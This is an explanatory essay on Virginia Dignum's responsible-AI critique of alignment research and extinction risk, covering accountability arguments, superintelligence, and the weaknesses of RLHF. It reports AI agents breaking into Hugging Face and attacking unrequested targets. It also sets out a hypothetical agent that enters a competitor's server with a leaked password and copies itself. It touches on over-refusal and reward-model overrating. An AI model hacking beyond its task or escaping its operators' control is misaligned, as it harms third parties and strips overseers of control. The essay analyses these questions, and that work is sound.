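# The Responsible-AI Critique of AI Alignment and Existential Risk

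## The two schools and the terms of their dispute

The responsible-AI critique of AI alignment holds that responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) lies with the people and institutions that build and deploy it. Its best-known advocate is Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden. She and a loose group of mostly European researchers, here called the responsible-AI school, think the effort to "align" machines with human values misstates the problem. Several of them add that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that governments could deal with now. Their opponents, the alignment researchers, study how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, and think that failing to do so could be catastrophic.

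### Four terms

Responsible AI is the study and practice of building and using AI systems ethically, with identifiable people accountable for the results. In Esbri's *HELLO THERE! Virginia Dignum* (2024), an interview aimed at small businesses, Dignum started from AI's effects on society and called for robust, reliable and transparent systems with clear processes for dealing with errors. The University of Twente's *UT Philosophy Professor Mieke Boon to give keynote at BNAIC 2026* (2026), a lecture notice, lists the field's usual topics as transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy and safety.

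A dispute over an airline ticket is a good everyday example. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline refused the refund. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, which made the airline responsible for it. International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business*, which recounts the case, notes that a small-claims ruling applies only to the parties before the tribunal, so the case illustrates the idea but does not settle the law.

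Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what its designers, its users or people in general want. Suppose a company trains a customer-service program to close as many conversations as possible, and the program learns to close them without solving anybody's problem. The program is misaligned because the company rewarded closed conversations when it wanted solved problems. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* defines alignment more narrowly, as the attempt to make a system smarter than its builders still do what they intend. This case worries alignment researchers most.

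Value alignment aims at human values, not only at instructions or intentions. For example, a navigation app that gives every driver the quickest route may fill the street outside a primary school with cars as children arrive in the morning. The app serves the drivers' intentions but doesn't account for the children's safety, which parents, residents and probably the drivers care about. An app aligned with human values would give the children's safety some weight, and somebody would have to decide how much.

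The responsible-AI school objects chiefly to value alignment, though using the phrase does not reliably show which side a speaker is on. Dignum herself told Olsson (2024), in *Professor*, a profile on her university's website, that the challenge was to develop systems that are "reliable, transparent and aligned with human values". The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI*, apparently another translation of the same interview, has "in line with human values" instead, so the exact wording matters little.

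An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a very large asteroid on course for the Earth. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people but does not qualify, because the world recovered. With AI, alignment researchers most fear an existential catastrophe caused by loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Present harms, by contrast, are the damage that AI and other automated systems already do, such as discrimination against a job applicant or a wrongful accusation of fraud.

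### Virginia Dignum

Dignum comes from Portugal and studied applied mathematics in Lisbon. Her first job, in 1986, was on an AI system to help plan the city's social housing. Because its data were out of date, the system proposed a house for a family when other people were already living there. She told Olsson that she realised even then that AI carries risks.

In 1987 she moved to the Netherlands, where she took a second master's degree, this time in AI. She told the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, that she then spent some time in Swaziland (now Eswatini), teaching and writing software. She spent the following years consulting and working on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. She received her doctorate from Utrecht University in 2004 and later worked at Delft University of Technology. Umeå recruited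 her through a large Swedish research programme in AI, and she now holds a chair there in responsible AI. *The AI agenda*, an interview by the Swedish research institute RISE, still describes her as associated with Delft.

She also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI and joined the United Nations advisory body on AI in 2023. She wrote *The AI Paradox* for general readers, and The Nation's *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* places the book in a humanist tradition of AI criticism nearly as old as the field.

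Dignum's technical research helps to explain her position. She studied software agents, which are programs that act on somebody's behalf and deal with other programs, for instance by bidding in an online auction. The agents in such a system may belong to different owners, who cannot look inside each other's code, so researchers borrowed the idea of a norm from human institutions. In this field, a norm is an explicit rule about what an agent may, must or must not do. For example, an auction might require a buyer who wins a lot to pay within a day or leave the auction. The rule specifies who has the duty, what it is, when it is due and what happens after a breach. The organiser can check compliance just by seeing whether the money arrived. Dignum's doctoral thesis modelled whole organisations of agents in this way, setting out the roles and norms while leaving open how the program in each role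 works inside.

People write such norms, and other people can read them, object to them and have them changed. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has nothing comparable. Developers train it on vast quantities of text, and its behavior depends on billions of numerical settings, none of which states a rule. Dignum told the Carnegie Council in July 2026 that AI built on rules, plans and causal relations is much more transparent than data-driven AI and easier to regulate, though she granted that it has problems too. Her years of work with written norms probably led her to look first to a rule's author when something goes wrong. This is an inference from her career, not something she said. Inspecting the rules does not reveal every fault, however, since in Lisbon the fault was in the housing records.

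### Her allies

Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft, works in the tradition of system safety, which developed around aircraft, weapons and industrial plants. He holds that safety is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the software and the people, organisations and rules around it, so improving the software alone cannot make the system safe.

Dobbe also contributed to a critique of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Adam Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues at Umeå, who led the work, argue that raters' preferences are not enough to justify developers' claims that a model is helpful, honest and harmless.

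Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, regards an AI system as a manufactured product for which its makers and owners are responsible, and she opposes building machines to which people would owe moral duties. Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, thinks AI ethics should include the environmental impact of developing and running AI systems. She has also argued against attempts to build machines that reason morally. Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who moved from Oxford to Yale, regards AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that it gets things done without understanding them. In his view, moral responsibility stays with human beings.

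AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation with offices in Berlin and Zurich, investigates automated decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the organisation, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who praise AI as humanity's saviour and those who see it as an existential threat both miss the real questions of responsibility. They add that AlgorithmWatch takes both long-term and current risks seriously.

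These people agree on where responsibility lies but differ on much else. Dobbe's subject is engineering practice, the Umeå critique concerns one training method, and van Wynsberghe's work on energy has little to do with either. They also differ on extinction. The concession by Müller and Spielkamp is hard to reconcile with Dignum's flat denial, in September 2026, that AI will kill everyone. An objection to one of them may therefore not apply to the others.

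### The alignment researchers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thinks the danger comes from machines that pursue a fixed objective very competently. He would rather build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, he describes how an out-of-control AI that judged that humans were in its way might spread new pathogens or persuade people to start a nuclear war. He stresses that these fears are not about current systems, and he expects more danger from human misuse over the next year or two.

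Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He expects AI systems to become much more powerful, and he founded the organisation LawZero to develop a safe alternative that the public could audit. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and the closest Dignum has to a local opponent, has argued in Sweden for years that catastrophe from advanced AI is a serious possibility.

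Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, takes the most extreme position. He thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the most able people) with anything like present methods, everyone will die, a claim he put in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, a hostile account, calls him "the ultimate AI doomer". Russell and Yudkowsky disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Many other alignment researchers work at the companies that build the most advanced systems, which affects how critics hear their warnings.

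### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

The disagreement predates 2023 but became a public quarrel that year. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed the letter, but Yudkowsky did not because he thought its demands were too weak. The leading laboratories did not pause their work.

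In May, hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top American laboratories, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the March letter, which also covered disinformation and jobs, the statement addressed only extinction.

Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The other side responded quickly. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a Dutch opinion piece, called Sunak's interview with Elon Musk that week an alarm bell for safety engineers, given the safety record of Musk's companies. The two sides were already using the word "safety" differently.

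The dispute intensified again in the summer of 2026. In July an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own tools had also carried out hacks. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. Dignum answered them on 31 July in "Pacing is not direction", an essay in her online collection *Thinking in Public*.

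In the second week of September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives the date as Tuesday the 8th, while Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives it as Wednesday, probably because of the time difference. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

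Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on the Wednesday that Coxon was right about what people in the company believe. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The figure received worldwide attention, but a qualification he posted afterwards received less. International Business Times reports that he considers the risk from current models low and is worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

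In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, published on 10 September, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, and that some of the messaging could be marketing, since both companies were about to sell shares to the public. Hubinger's percentage also became a subject of dispute.

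Two essays followed on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents in the Hugging Face affair had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, ranging from placing outside evaluators in the companies to coordination between states. He still disagreed with the signatories of 2023, writing that a pause "made little sense back then", when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger.

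Dignum published her essay "No, AI will not kill us all. But handing companies control without accountability might" the same day. She opens by explaining that journalists from at least five countries had been asking her about AI "taking control" and about the probabilities in the press. Given the date, she was probably answering the researchers' posts, not Amodei.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 2026, Amodei rejects the idea that AI comes with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that its risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. The motto of Dignum's site is "AI is a choice, not a destiny".

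## Why Dignum says responsibility stays with people and institutions

Dignum has argued since at least 2017 that people answer for what AI systems do. She has never set the argument out in steps, but her books, essays and interviews contain nearly all of them. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. An AI system is an artefact. People decide to make it, design it, build it and put it to use.
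2. An AI agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights for everything it does, and people or organisations grant all of these.
3. Whoever grants these things keeps control over what the agent does with them.
4. Only people and their organisations can answer for the consequences.
5. So when an agent does harm, some person or organisation failed to set limits or to supervise it. The harm is a failure of governance.

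Dignum says little to defend the claim about control, which she treats as following from the fact that people built the system. She gives more support to her other claims.

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook for undergraduates, Dignum (2019) uses an apple pie to explain why it matters that AI is an artefact. A recipe doesn't turn itself into a pie, and the result also depends on the baker and the apples. An AI system likewise depends on more than its algorithm. People choose who will build and test it and what data to use, which may reflect the people concerned or may just be a free download from the internet. She told the Carnegie Council that AI is therefore unlike the weather, because people can prepare for rain but can't change it, whereas they can build an AI system differently or not build it.

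Dignum (2026) points out in *No, AI will not kill us all*, her essay of 12 September, that hacking, acquiring resources and self-improvement are actions in the world, which take computing power, energy, money and access rights. Suppose a company lets an agent book its travel and gives it an email account, a company credit card and permission to spend. If the agent then buys forty tickets to the wrong city, it is natural to ask why the card had no limit. Dignum makes the same point with cars. Engineers can build one that reaches 300 km/h, but a town can still enforce a limit of 30 km/h outside a school.

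A tribunal can order a bank to explain why it refused a mortgage and to compensate the applicant, but it can get neither from the bank's software. Dignum concludes in the textbook that "responsibility can never lie with the AI system", even when designers could not foresee what it would do. She wants "chains of responsibility" that link a system's behaviour to the people involved. Some politicians, notably in the European Parliament, had suggested giving AI systems a form of legal personality. She thinks this idea owes more to science fiction than to science and is unnecessary, because the companies and people the systems act for already have legal personality.

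The conclusion is in the September essay, where Dignum writes that "deploying agents with broad permissions and without oversight is a governance failure".

Dignum also firmly and repeatedly denies that AI systems have a will or intentions, but readers who find this too confident can still accept most of her argument about responsibility. An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work, even though the employee has a will of her own. Similarly, if an AI system turned out to have goals in a full sense, the company would still be responsible for deploying it.

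### What changed after 2017

Dignum was once more willing to call a machine responsible. In *Responsible Autonomy*, a paper from her time at Delft, Dignum (2017) asked how machines should decide when every option is bad. Her examples included a self-driving car that must hit somebody and a medicine dispenser with too little medicine for its two patients.

She described four ways to handle such a decision. A person can make it, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot. Designers can build the rules into the surroundings, as with a smart highway that controls the cars, so that no car faces the dilemma. The machine can choose at random, on the theory that deliberately choosing between two wrongs is worse than leaving it to chance. Or the machine can weigh right and wrong itself and explain its decision in moral terms, which makes it an artificial moral agent.

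In most of these cases, the paper also holds the person who decides answerable for the decision, or the institution behind the road if the road decides. But for the artificial moral agent, Dignum listed the system itself as both accountable, because it can explain its decision, and responsible, because it deliberated. She was also working on formal definitions that might help settle whether autonomous systems should have legal personality, an idea she dismissed two years later.

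Some of this change is only in vocabulary. In the 2017 paper, "responsibility" meant being in charge, or being the cause of a success or failure, and "accountability" meant answerability, blame and liability. A machine that causes an accident is responsible in the causal sense, and Dignum would presumably still say so. But in 2017 she also described the machine as accountable, which contradicts her 2019 position.

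Dignum's definitions still contain a trace of the older view. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes her definition of accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions to the users and others "with whom the system interacts", which describes something the system should be able to do. Her definition of responsibility, by contrast, concerns developers and organisations. The two definitions are compatible if the software has to supply the explanation and an organisation has to take responsibility for it.

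Dignum's 2019 textbook still has a chapter on whether AI systems can be ethical, including how to design artificial moral agents. Yorke-Smith (2020), a computer scientist at Delft who reviewed the book, quotes her description of responsible AI as a code of behaviour for AI systems "but, most importantly, for us". He took this to be the book's central point and asked who would disagree with it. He also wanted case studies and noted that the book does not explain in detail how people should act on their responsibility, though he thought this was hardly to be expected from a book about principles.

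This friendly review contains a serious complaint. Almost everyone agrees that people are responsible for AI, but it is much harder to say which people are responsible for which part of the harm, and what they should have done instead.

Dignum's claim about control has hardly changed since 2017, when she wrote that AI systems are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". Two sentences later she conceded that people cannot always direct or predict the consequences of systems that adapt to changing surroundings. She did not explain how both could be true. Nine years later, in *The AI Paradox*, she writes that "Since we build it, we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices." She still infers control directly from the fact that people build the systems, although those systems are now far more capable and far harder to inspect.

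### The case against moral machines

Other members of the responsible-AI school had stronger doubts about artificial moral agents than Dignum had in 2017. Bryson, the earliest of them, argued with Philip Kime in 2011 that people wrongly see machines as moral agents, in a paper whose title calls a machine "just an artifact". Bryson opposes machines having moral claims on people partly because she worries that a manufacturer could then shift blame onto its product.

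Dignum cited the 2011 paper for the view that the whole responsibility lies with the developer, but she did not adopt it. She replied that the chain of responsibility is getting longer, and elsewhere in her own paper she included users, owners and manufacturers in it. Her position seems better, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic program made for adults and uses it on infants has made its own mistake, whatever the developer did.

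The fullest critique came a year after Dignum's paper, from her own university. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) starts from a common claim in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral behaviour into machines. The claim is that robots need to be able to reason morally because they will inevitably play a larger part in people's lives. Supporters add that such robots would prevent harm, earn the public's trust and refuse immoral uses. Some also expect them to reason better about morality than people do, or hope that building them would teach us about morality.

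Van Wynsberghe and Robbins found none of these reasons good enough and recommended a moratorium on selling such machines until someone offered better reasons. In reply to the argument about harm, they said that preventing it requires safe machines, and that safety does not require moral reasoning. A lawnmower that stops when its sensor detects a foot, for example, prevents an injury without any moral reasoning.

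Other philosophers have objected to the moratorium and argued that there are still strong reasons to develop artificial moral agents responsibly. Their best cases are probably those in which no person is available when a decision has to be made and the designers could not list every situation in advance. For example, a rescue robot that is out of radio contact in a collapsed building has to choose which victim to go to first. The lawnmower example doesn't help here, because each choice leaves somebody in danger.

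Even if the defenders are right that such machines would be useful, it doesn't follow that the machines take over any responsibility. People decided to send a robot that would have to choose, and they decided what it would take into account. Dignum's claim that responsibility stays with people and institutions would hold even if van Wynsberghe and Robbins were wrong about the moratorium.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* applies similar reasoning to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and tests for it by asking whether the system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The author thinks the agents fail this test because they were pursuing assigned goals all along, so accountability rests with whoever set the goals and the conditions. But he also reports that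 a minority of the agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical, which may be a problem for the test. He could answer that the refusals came from training and so were not the agents' own, but then it's unclear what a machine could ever do to pass. Dignum's argument is safer without the test, since it depends on who can answer for the harm and not on where the goals came from.

### The superintelligence paradox

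In 2019 Dignum wrote that her textbook was about the present and would not dwell on superintelligence, but *The AI Paradox*, published in February 2026, has a chapter on it.

Dignum thinks the usual idea of superintelligence rests on a mistake about human intelligence. The Nation quotes her comparison with aeroplanes, which fly better every year without anyone expecting them to lay eggs. She thinks progress in some human abilities, such as producing fluent text, does not lead to the other qualities that make people human. She also thinks intelligence was never the property of one mind. Humans developed it by living in groups and cooperating, and she concludes that "true superintelligence lies in human cooperation".

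Several AI companies say their goal is artificial general intelligence, often defined as a system more intelligent than any one of us. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Dignum said that such a system already exists, because she and her interviewer together were more intelligent than either of them alone. A society that cooperates well exceeds any individual by much more, so she would use AI to help people coordinate. According to The Nation, she favours a mix of smaller, specialised models over very large ones, a shift that would also weaken the few companies that can afford to train the large models.

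There is a good argument here that she doesn't quite make. A pharmaceutical company has far more expertise in chemistry than any government inspector or any one of its employees. Inspectors still visit its factories, and a regulator can take its products off the market. So something can be more capable than any individual and still answer to people. Anyone who assumes that superhuman ability must end human control has to explain why a machine would differ from a company in this respect.

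Her opponents can reply that a company consists of people, whom a court can summon and who can refuse to carry out an order. The superintelligence that alignment researchers fear could also run in many copies at once, and if cooperation makes a group intelligent, those copies can cooperate too. Dignum's reply succeeds against the definition she was given, but her opponents have a more demanding one in mind.

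Dignum has another reason for giving superintelligence less attention. In *The AI Paradox*, she describes climate change, inequality and the erosion of democracy as problems of governance, coordination and collective will, which more intelligence would not solve. For her, the danger is that people abdicate responsibility by treating AI as an autonomous decision-maker. A short, favourable Kirkus review of the book quotes her answer to the AI pioneers who have raised alarms: "We should be more concerned about those who develop, own and deploy these systems."

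Ben Tarnoff, who reviewed the book for The Nation, accepts that people make AI but thinks Dignum infers too much from this. He objects that a thing made by humans need not remain "within the ambit of human comprehension and control". Her favourite comparisons are with cars and aeroplanes, but an engineer can open up a car and see how it works, and nobody can do that with a large language model. Its developers understand the basic mechanism but can't say precisely why it gave a particular answer. He thinks her claims would have been easier to defend ten years ago.

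Tarnoff also points out that Dignum misreads *Frankenstein*. She calls language models "a cognitive Frankenstein's monster", meaning that they stitch together fragments of human writing and understand nothing. But the monster in Mary Shelley's novel teaches himself to read, loves *Paradise Lost*, and kills his maker's wife and brother. Tarnoff thinks this makes the comparison apt, because Frankenstein made the monster and could not control him.

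Tarnoff is not an alignment researcher, and says he doesn't worry about AI killing everyone. He would confine AI to certain uses. His objection is much stronger against the claim about control than against the claim about responsibility. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and its manufacturers were responsible for it throughout. Not knowing how something works doesn't always mean losing control of it either, since doctors could still limit the dose. Dignum's sentence about building AI doesn't distinguish control from responsibility, and a defender of her position would do better to separate them.

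### Her objection to "taking control"

Dignum's September essay opens by calling headlines such as "AI systems are taking control" irresponsible journalism. Dignum argues that they imply AI has a will of its own, which it does not, and shift attention away from the people responsible "towards something that no one can hold to account".

The complaint about attention is the stronger one. Two reports could describe the same event differently. In one, an algorithm cut off a woman's benefits. In the other, a ministry cut them off on the advice of an algorithm that it had bought and had not checked. Only the second report identifies an institution that she can sue and voters can punish. Companies have an obvious interest in the first version, and Air Canada tried something like it when it denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice.

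Dignum also worries that people see AI as inevitable. If AI simply happens to people, as the weather does, governments can only prepare for the consequences. She told the Carnegie Council that this belief has spread among policymakers as well as the public, when in fact a very small group of people is choosing what to build. The belief benefits that group, because people don't ask it to justify choices they think were inevitable.

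Her complaint about the will is weaker, because people can lose control of something that has no will. A driver whose brakes fail on a hill has lost control of the car, even though the car has no intentions. Alignment researchers use "loss of control" in this sense, as a claim about people's power over a system. "Taking control" is a bad phrase for this, and Dignum is right to object to it. But changing the headline to "People are losing control of AI systems" would have met her complaint about the will and still described what alignment researchers fear.

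Dignum would probably dislike the new headline too. In the essay she writes that "agents do not escape". They optimise for the goal people gave them and, if nobody set limits, pursue it blindly, as in the story of King Midas. She adds that researchers on software agents have studied how to set such limits for three decades. Her husband, Frank Dignum, started a series of workshops on agents and norms in 1996.

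### Three scenarios

Journalists had also asked Dignum how AI might cause a catastrophe. In the same essay, she goes through the usual scenarios and looks for the human decision each one depends on.

Dignum writes that an AI system can contribute to a nuclear exchange only if a state has connected automated systems to its warning or launch procedures and removed the human decision. A government would have to choose to do this, and she notes that arms control bodies are negotiating about that choice. She is largely right, because a government that keeps people in charge of launching has removed the simplest route to disaster.

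The word "only" is too strong, however. In Russell's version of the scenario, an AI persuades people to start a war, so people still make the decision, but the AI has corrupted the information behind it. An officer who trusts a false warning has also made a decision. Dignum could correctly reply that somebody chose to rely on the warning system, but requiring a human to press the button would not have prevented the disaster.

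Dignum concedes more about engineered pathogens. She accepts that AI can lower the knowledge barrier to making a biological weapon, and she calls the risk real and worth managing. But somebody still has to obtain materials, synthesise the pathogen, contain it and spread it, and regulators can watch for each of these steps. So she attributes the decision to several parties, including the person who wants the weapon, anybody who carelessly gives a tool access to laboratories or suppliers, and officials who deliberately ignore the danger.

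This is a fair description, and alignment researchers would accept much of it. But it makes the danger depend on how well many separate institutions do their work, and one careless supplier may be enough to cause harm. Calling the risk a governance issue makes it the job of governments, but doesn't show that the risk is small, and Dignum doesn't claim that it does.

The last scenario is what the essay calls "enslavement," in which an AI issues threats and people obey. Dignum replies that this would require an entity with its own goals and independent means of pursuing them, and that no such entity exists. In the version she considers realistic, a state or company uses AI to concentrate power, spy on people and coerce them. She calls this an old danger with a new tool and says there are laws against it. The laws are less reassuring than she suggests, since a state that wants to coerce its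 citizens can usually change the law.

The claim about independent means matters more than the claim about goals. A program without money, access or allies has no way to carry out a threat, but a threat from one that runs a power station is serious, whether or not the program wants anything in a human sense. The main question is therefore whether an AI system could obtain means that nobody intended to give it.

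Dignum places actual damage in a different category, which she calls "something else". It includes discriminatory automated decisions and the dependence of public services on a handful of companies. Her cases are the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office prosecutions. In all three, people trusted software that wrongly made others look like debtors or cheats.

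### A fraud model and the people behind it

An invented case shows how her argument applies to harms of this kind. A government agency pays benefits to 100,000 families, 1,000 of which are committing fraud. It buys a model that gives each family a risk score and flags those with high scores. The model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent families and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
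|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 families that the model flags, 900 are guilty, or about 15 per cent. This is because honest families outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false accusations than there are frauds to find.

A family that asks why the computer accused it will learn very little. But people made at least three decisions that turned the scores into harm:

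- The agency's data team chose the threshold, and a manager approved it. With a stricter one the model might catch only 60 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of honest families. It would then flag 1,095 families, of whom about 55 per cent would be guilty, and miss 400 frauds instead of 100. No calculation can determine which is better, because the answer depends on how bad it is to accuse an innocent family.
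- The agency's director chose the use. She ordered that a flag should stop a family's payments at once. A caseworker could have read each file first. At half an hour per file this would take about 2,900 hours, or less than two years of one person's work.
- The ministry wrote the appeal rules. Families have two weeks to object, and the letter gives no reasons. If one in five of the innocent families manages to object in time and wins, 3,960 still stand accused.

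None of these people had to understand how the model works to predict most of the harm. They could have calculated it from two error rates and the number of families before sending any letters. This is why cases like it suit Dignum's argument so well. The ministry allowed poor families two weeks and gave them no reasons, so it would be absurd to say that the AI had turned against them.

The case also shows what she would want in place beforehand. *Designing for Accountable Agents* describes three conditions that the computer scientist Michael Winikoff proposed for trusting an autonomous system: people can seek redress through a social framework, the system can explain a decision that hurts someone, and somebody has verified that it behaves as it should. The invented agency met none of these conditions, and only the explanation depends on how the model works.

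Dividing the blame is harder. Suppose the vendor measured the error rate in one city, but the model wrongly flags 8 per cent of honest families in the countryside. If most families live there, the number of false accusations could approach 7,900. The vendor should perhaps have tested more widely, and the agency should perhaps have asked. Dignum raises the same difficulty in the textbook, using a parole decision, a medical diagnosis and a refused mortgage. She lists the developer, the providers of the data, the makers of the sensors, the legislator who authorised the system and the user who accepted its output, and admits that distributing responsibility among them is not simple. Still, everyone on her list is a person or an organisation that a court or a parliamentary inquiry could question.

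### Access and control

The fraud model is an easy case in one important respect, because the officials who give it access also keep control of it. It only produces a number. It can't stop a payment or send a letter unless an official has connected it to the payment system or the post, and if the official disconnects it, the accusations stop.

An agent that can run code and use the internet is different. Suppose a company asks one to collect prices from other companies' websites. The agent finds a password that somebody carelessly left on a public page and uses it to enter a competitor's server. Dignum writes that people grant all of an agent's access. That is true here if it means that the operator gave the agent the means to start, but false if it means that the owner of each resource agreed to its use, because the competitor did not.

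The weaker reading is enough to make the operator responsible. The company released an agent onto the internet without adequate limits, so it should answer for the break-in, much as a tiger's owner answers for what the tiger does after it escapes. But being responsible does not put the company in control of the agent, any more than it puts the owner in control of the escaped tiger. To keep control, the company would have to notice what the agent was doing, understand it in time, and still be able to stop it. If the agent had copied itself to the competitor's server, switching off the company's own computers would not be enough.

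Dignum's argument therefore depends most on the premise that people who give an agent access keep control of it, which is also the premise she defends least. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* describes how this premise could fail gradually, as a series of reasonable delegations separates people's formal authority from their effective control. If the premise holds, better permissions and supervision will deal with harmful agents, as she says. If it fails, people are still responsible, but their mistake was giving the agent access at all, and supervising it afterwards may not help. Whether the premise holds depends on what particular systems can do with their access and how quickly their operators can revoke it, so the fact that people built the agent doesn't settle the question.

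## The objection to aligning machines with human values

Dignum's argument about responsibility would hold even if developers could make AI systems behave exactly as they wished. Several of her allies argue separately that RLHF, the usual method for trying to do this, does not give a language model human values and cannot make it safe. Their objections don't depend on any view about extinction.

### How RLHF works

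Training on text teaches a language model only to predict the next word, so it can continue a recipe or a scientific paper, but it can also continue a racist rant. RLHF comes after this stage and has three steps:

1. People compare outputs. The company shows its raters a question with two or more answers that the model has written, and asks which is better by some standard, such as helpfulness.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model that gives any answer a score, and developers adjust it until the scores predict which answers the raters chose.
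3. Developers train the language model to score well. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's settings so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the usual version, if answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). This is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by one point, and 88 per cent when A leads by two. In the third step, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model trained only for a high score tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates.

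The reward model saves a lot of human work. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who warned in September 2026 about loss of control, and his colleagues used the method to train programs to play video games and control simulated robots. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the programs did, and the reward model judged the rest. Some developers have since dropped the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Others have replaced the raters with another language model, which by one estimate costs a tenth as much.

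### Helpful, honest and harmless

The usual standards, that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, come from Anthropic. Amanda Askell and colleagues there proposed them in 2021, partly because the words are "simple and memorable". Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, adopted the three words as a pragmatic definition of an aligned assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and many other developers did the same.

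Seven researchers at Umeå, Delft and VU Amsterdam, including Dobbe, made the responsible-AI school's fullest criticism in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani et al., 2025). They accept that RLHF has improved language models, but argue that it is "deeply insufficient" for making AI safe or ethical and may do harm if people treat it as a complete solution. They ran no experiments of their own and relied on analysis and other people's findings.

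Critics think the three goals are too vague. Bai's team wrote that they "simply let" their crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". If a user asks how to fast for five days, one rater may think any instructions are harmful, while another thinks refusing is more harmful because the user will fast anyway and do it badly. Both are following the company's guidance, and the reward model blends their answers into one score.

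In a prompt for judging harmlessness, Anthropic asked which of two answers was less harmful and told the judge to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that the less harmful answer may still be harmful, and that politeness and harmlessness differ. For example, a curt warning never to mix two cleaning products is less polite but less harmful than a friendly recipe for mixing them.

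Askell's team anticipated part of this objection. They called their criteria subjective and wrote that "those who deploy an AI will need to take responsibility" for how alignment is defined. The critics think later researchers forgot this warning.

Developers have since written much longer documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, so the complaint about vagueness is weaker now than it was in 2022. But longer documents don't settle every case. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. Human moderators with a rulebook make the same mistake, though they can ask a colleague.

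The goals also conflict. A model trained too hard for harmlessness may refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. It may also refuse to tell a story about a trans person, and that refusal is itself harmful because it treats trans people as an improper subject.

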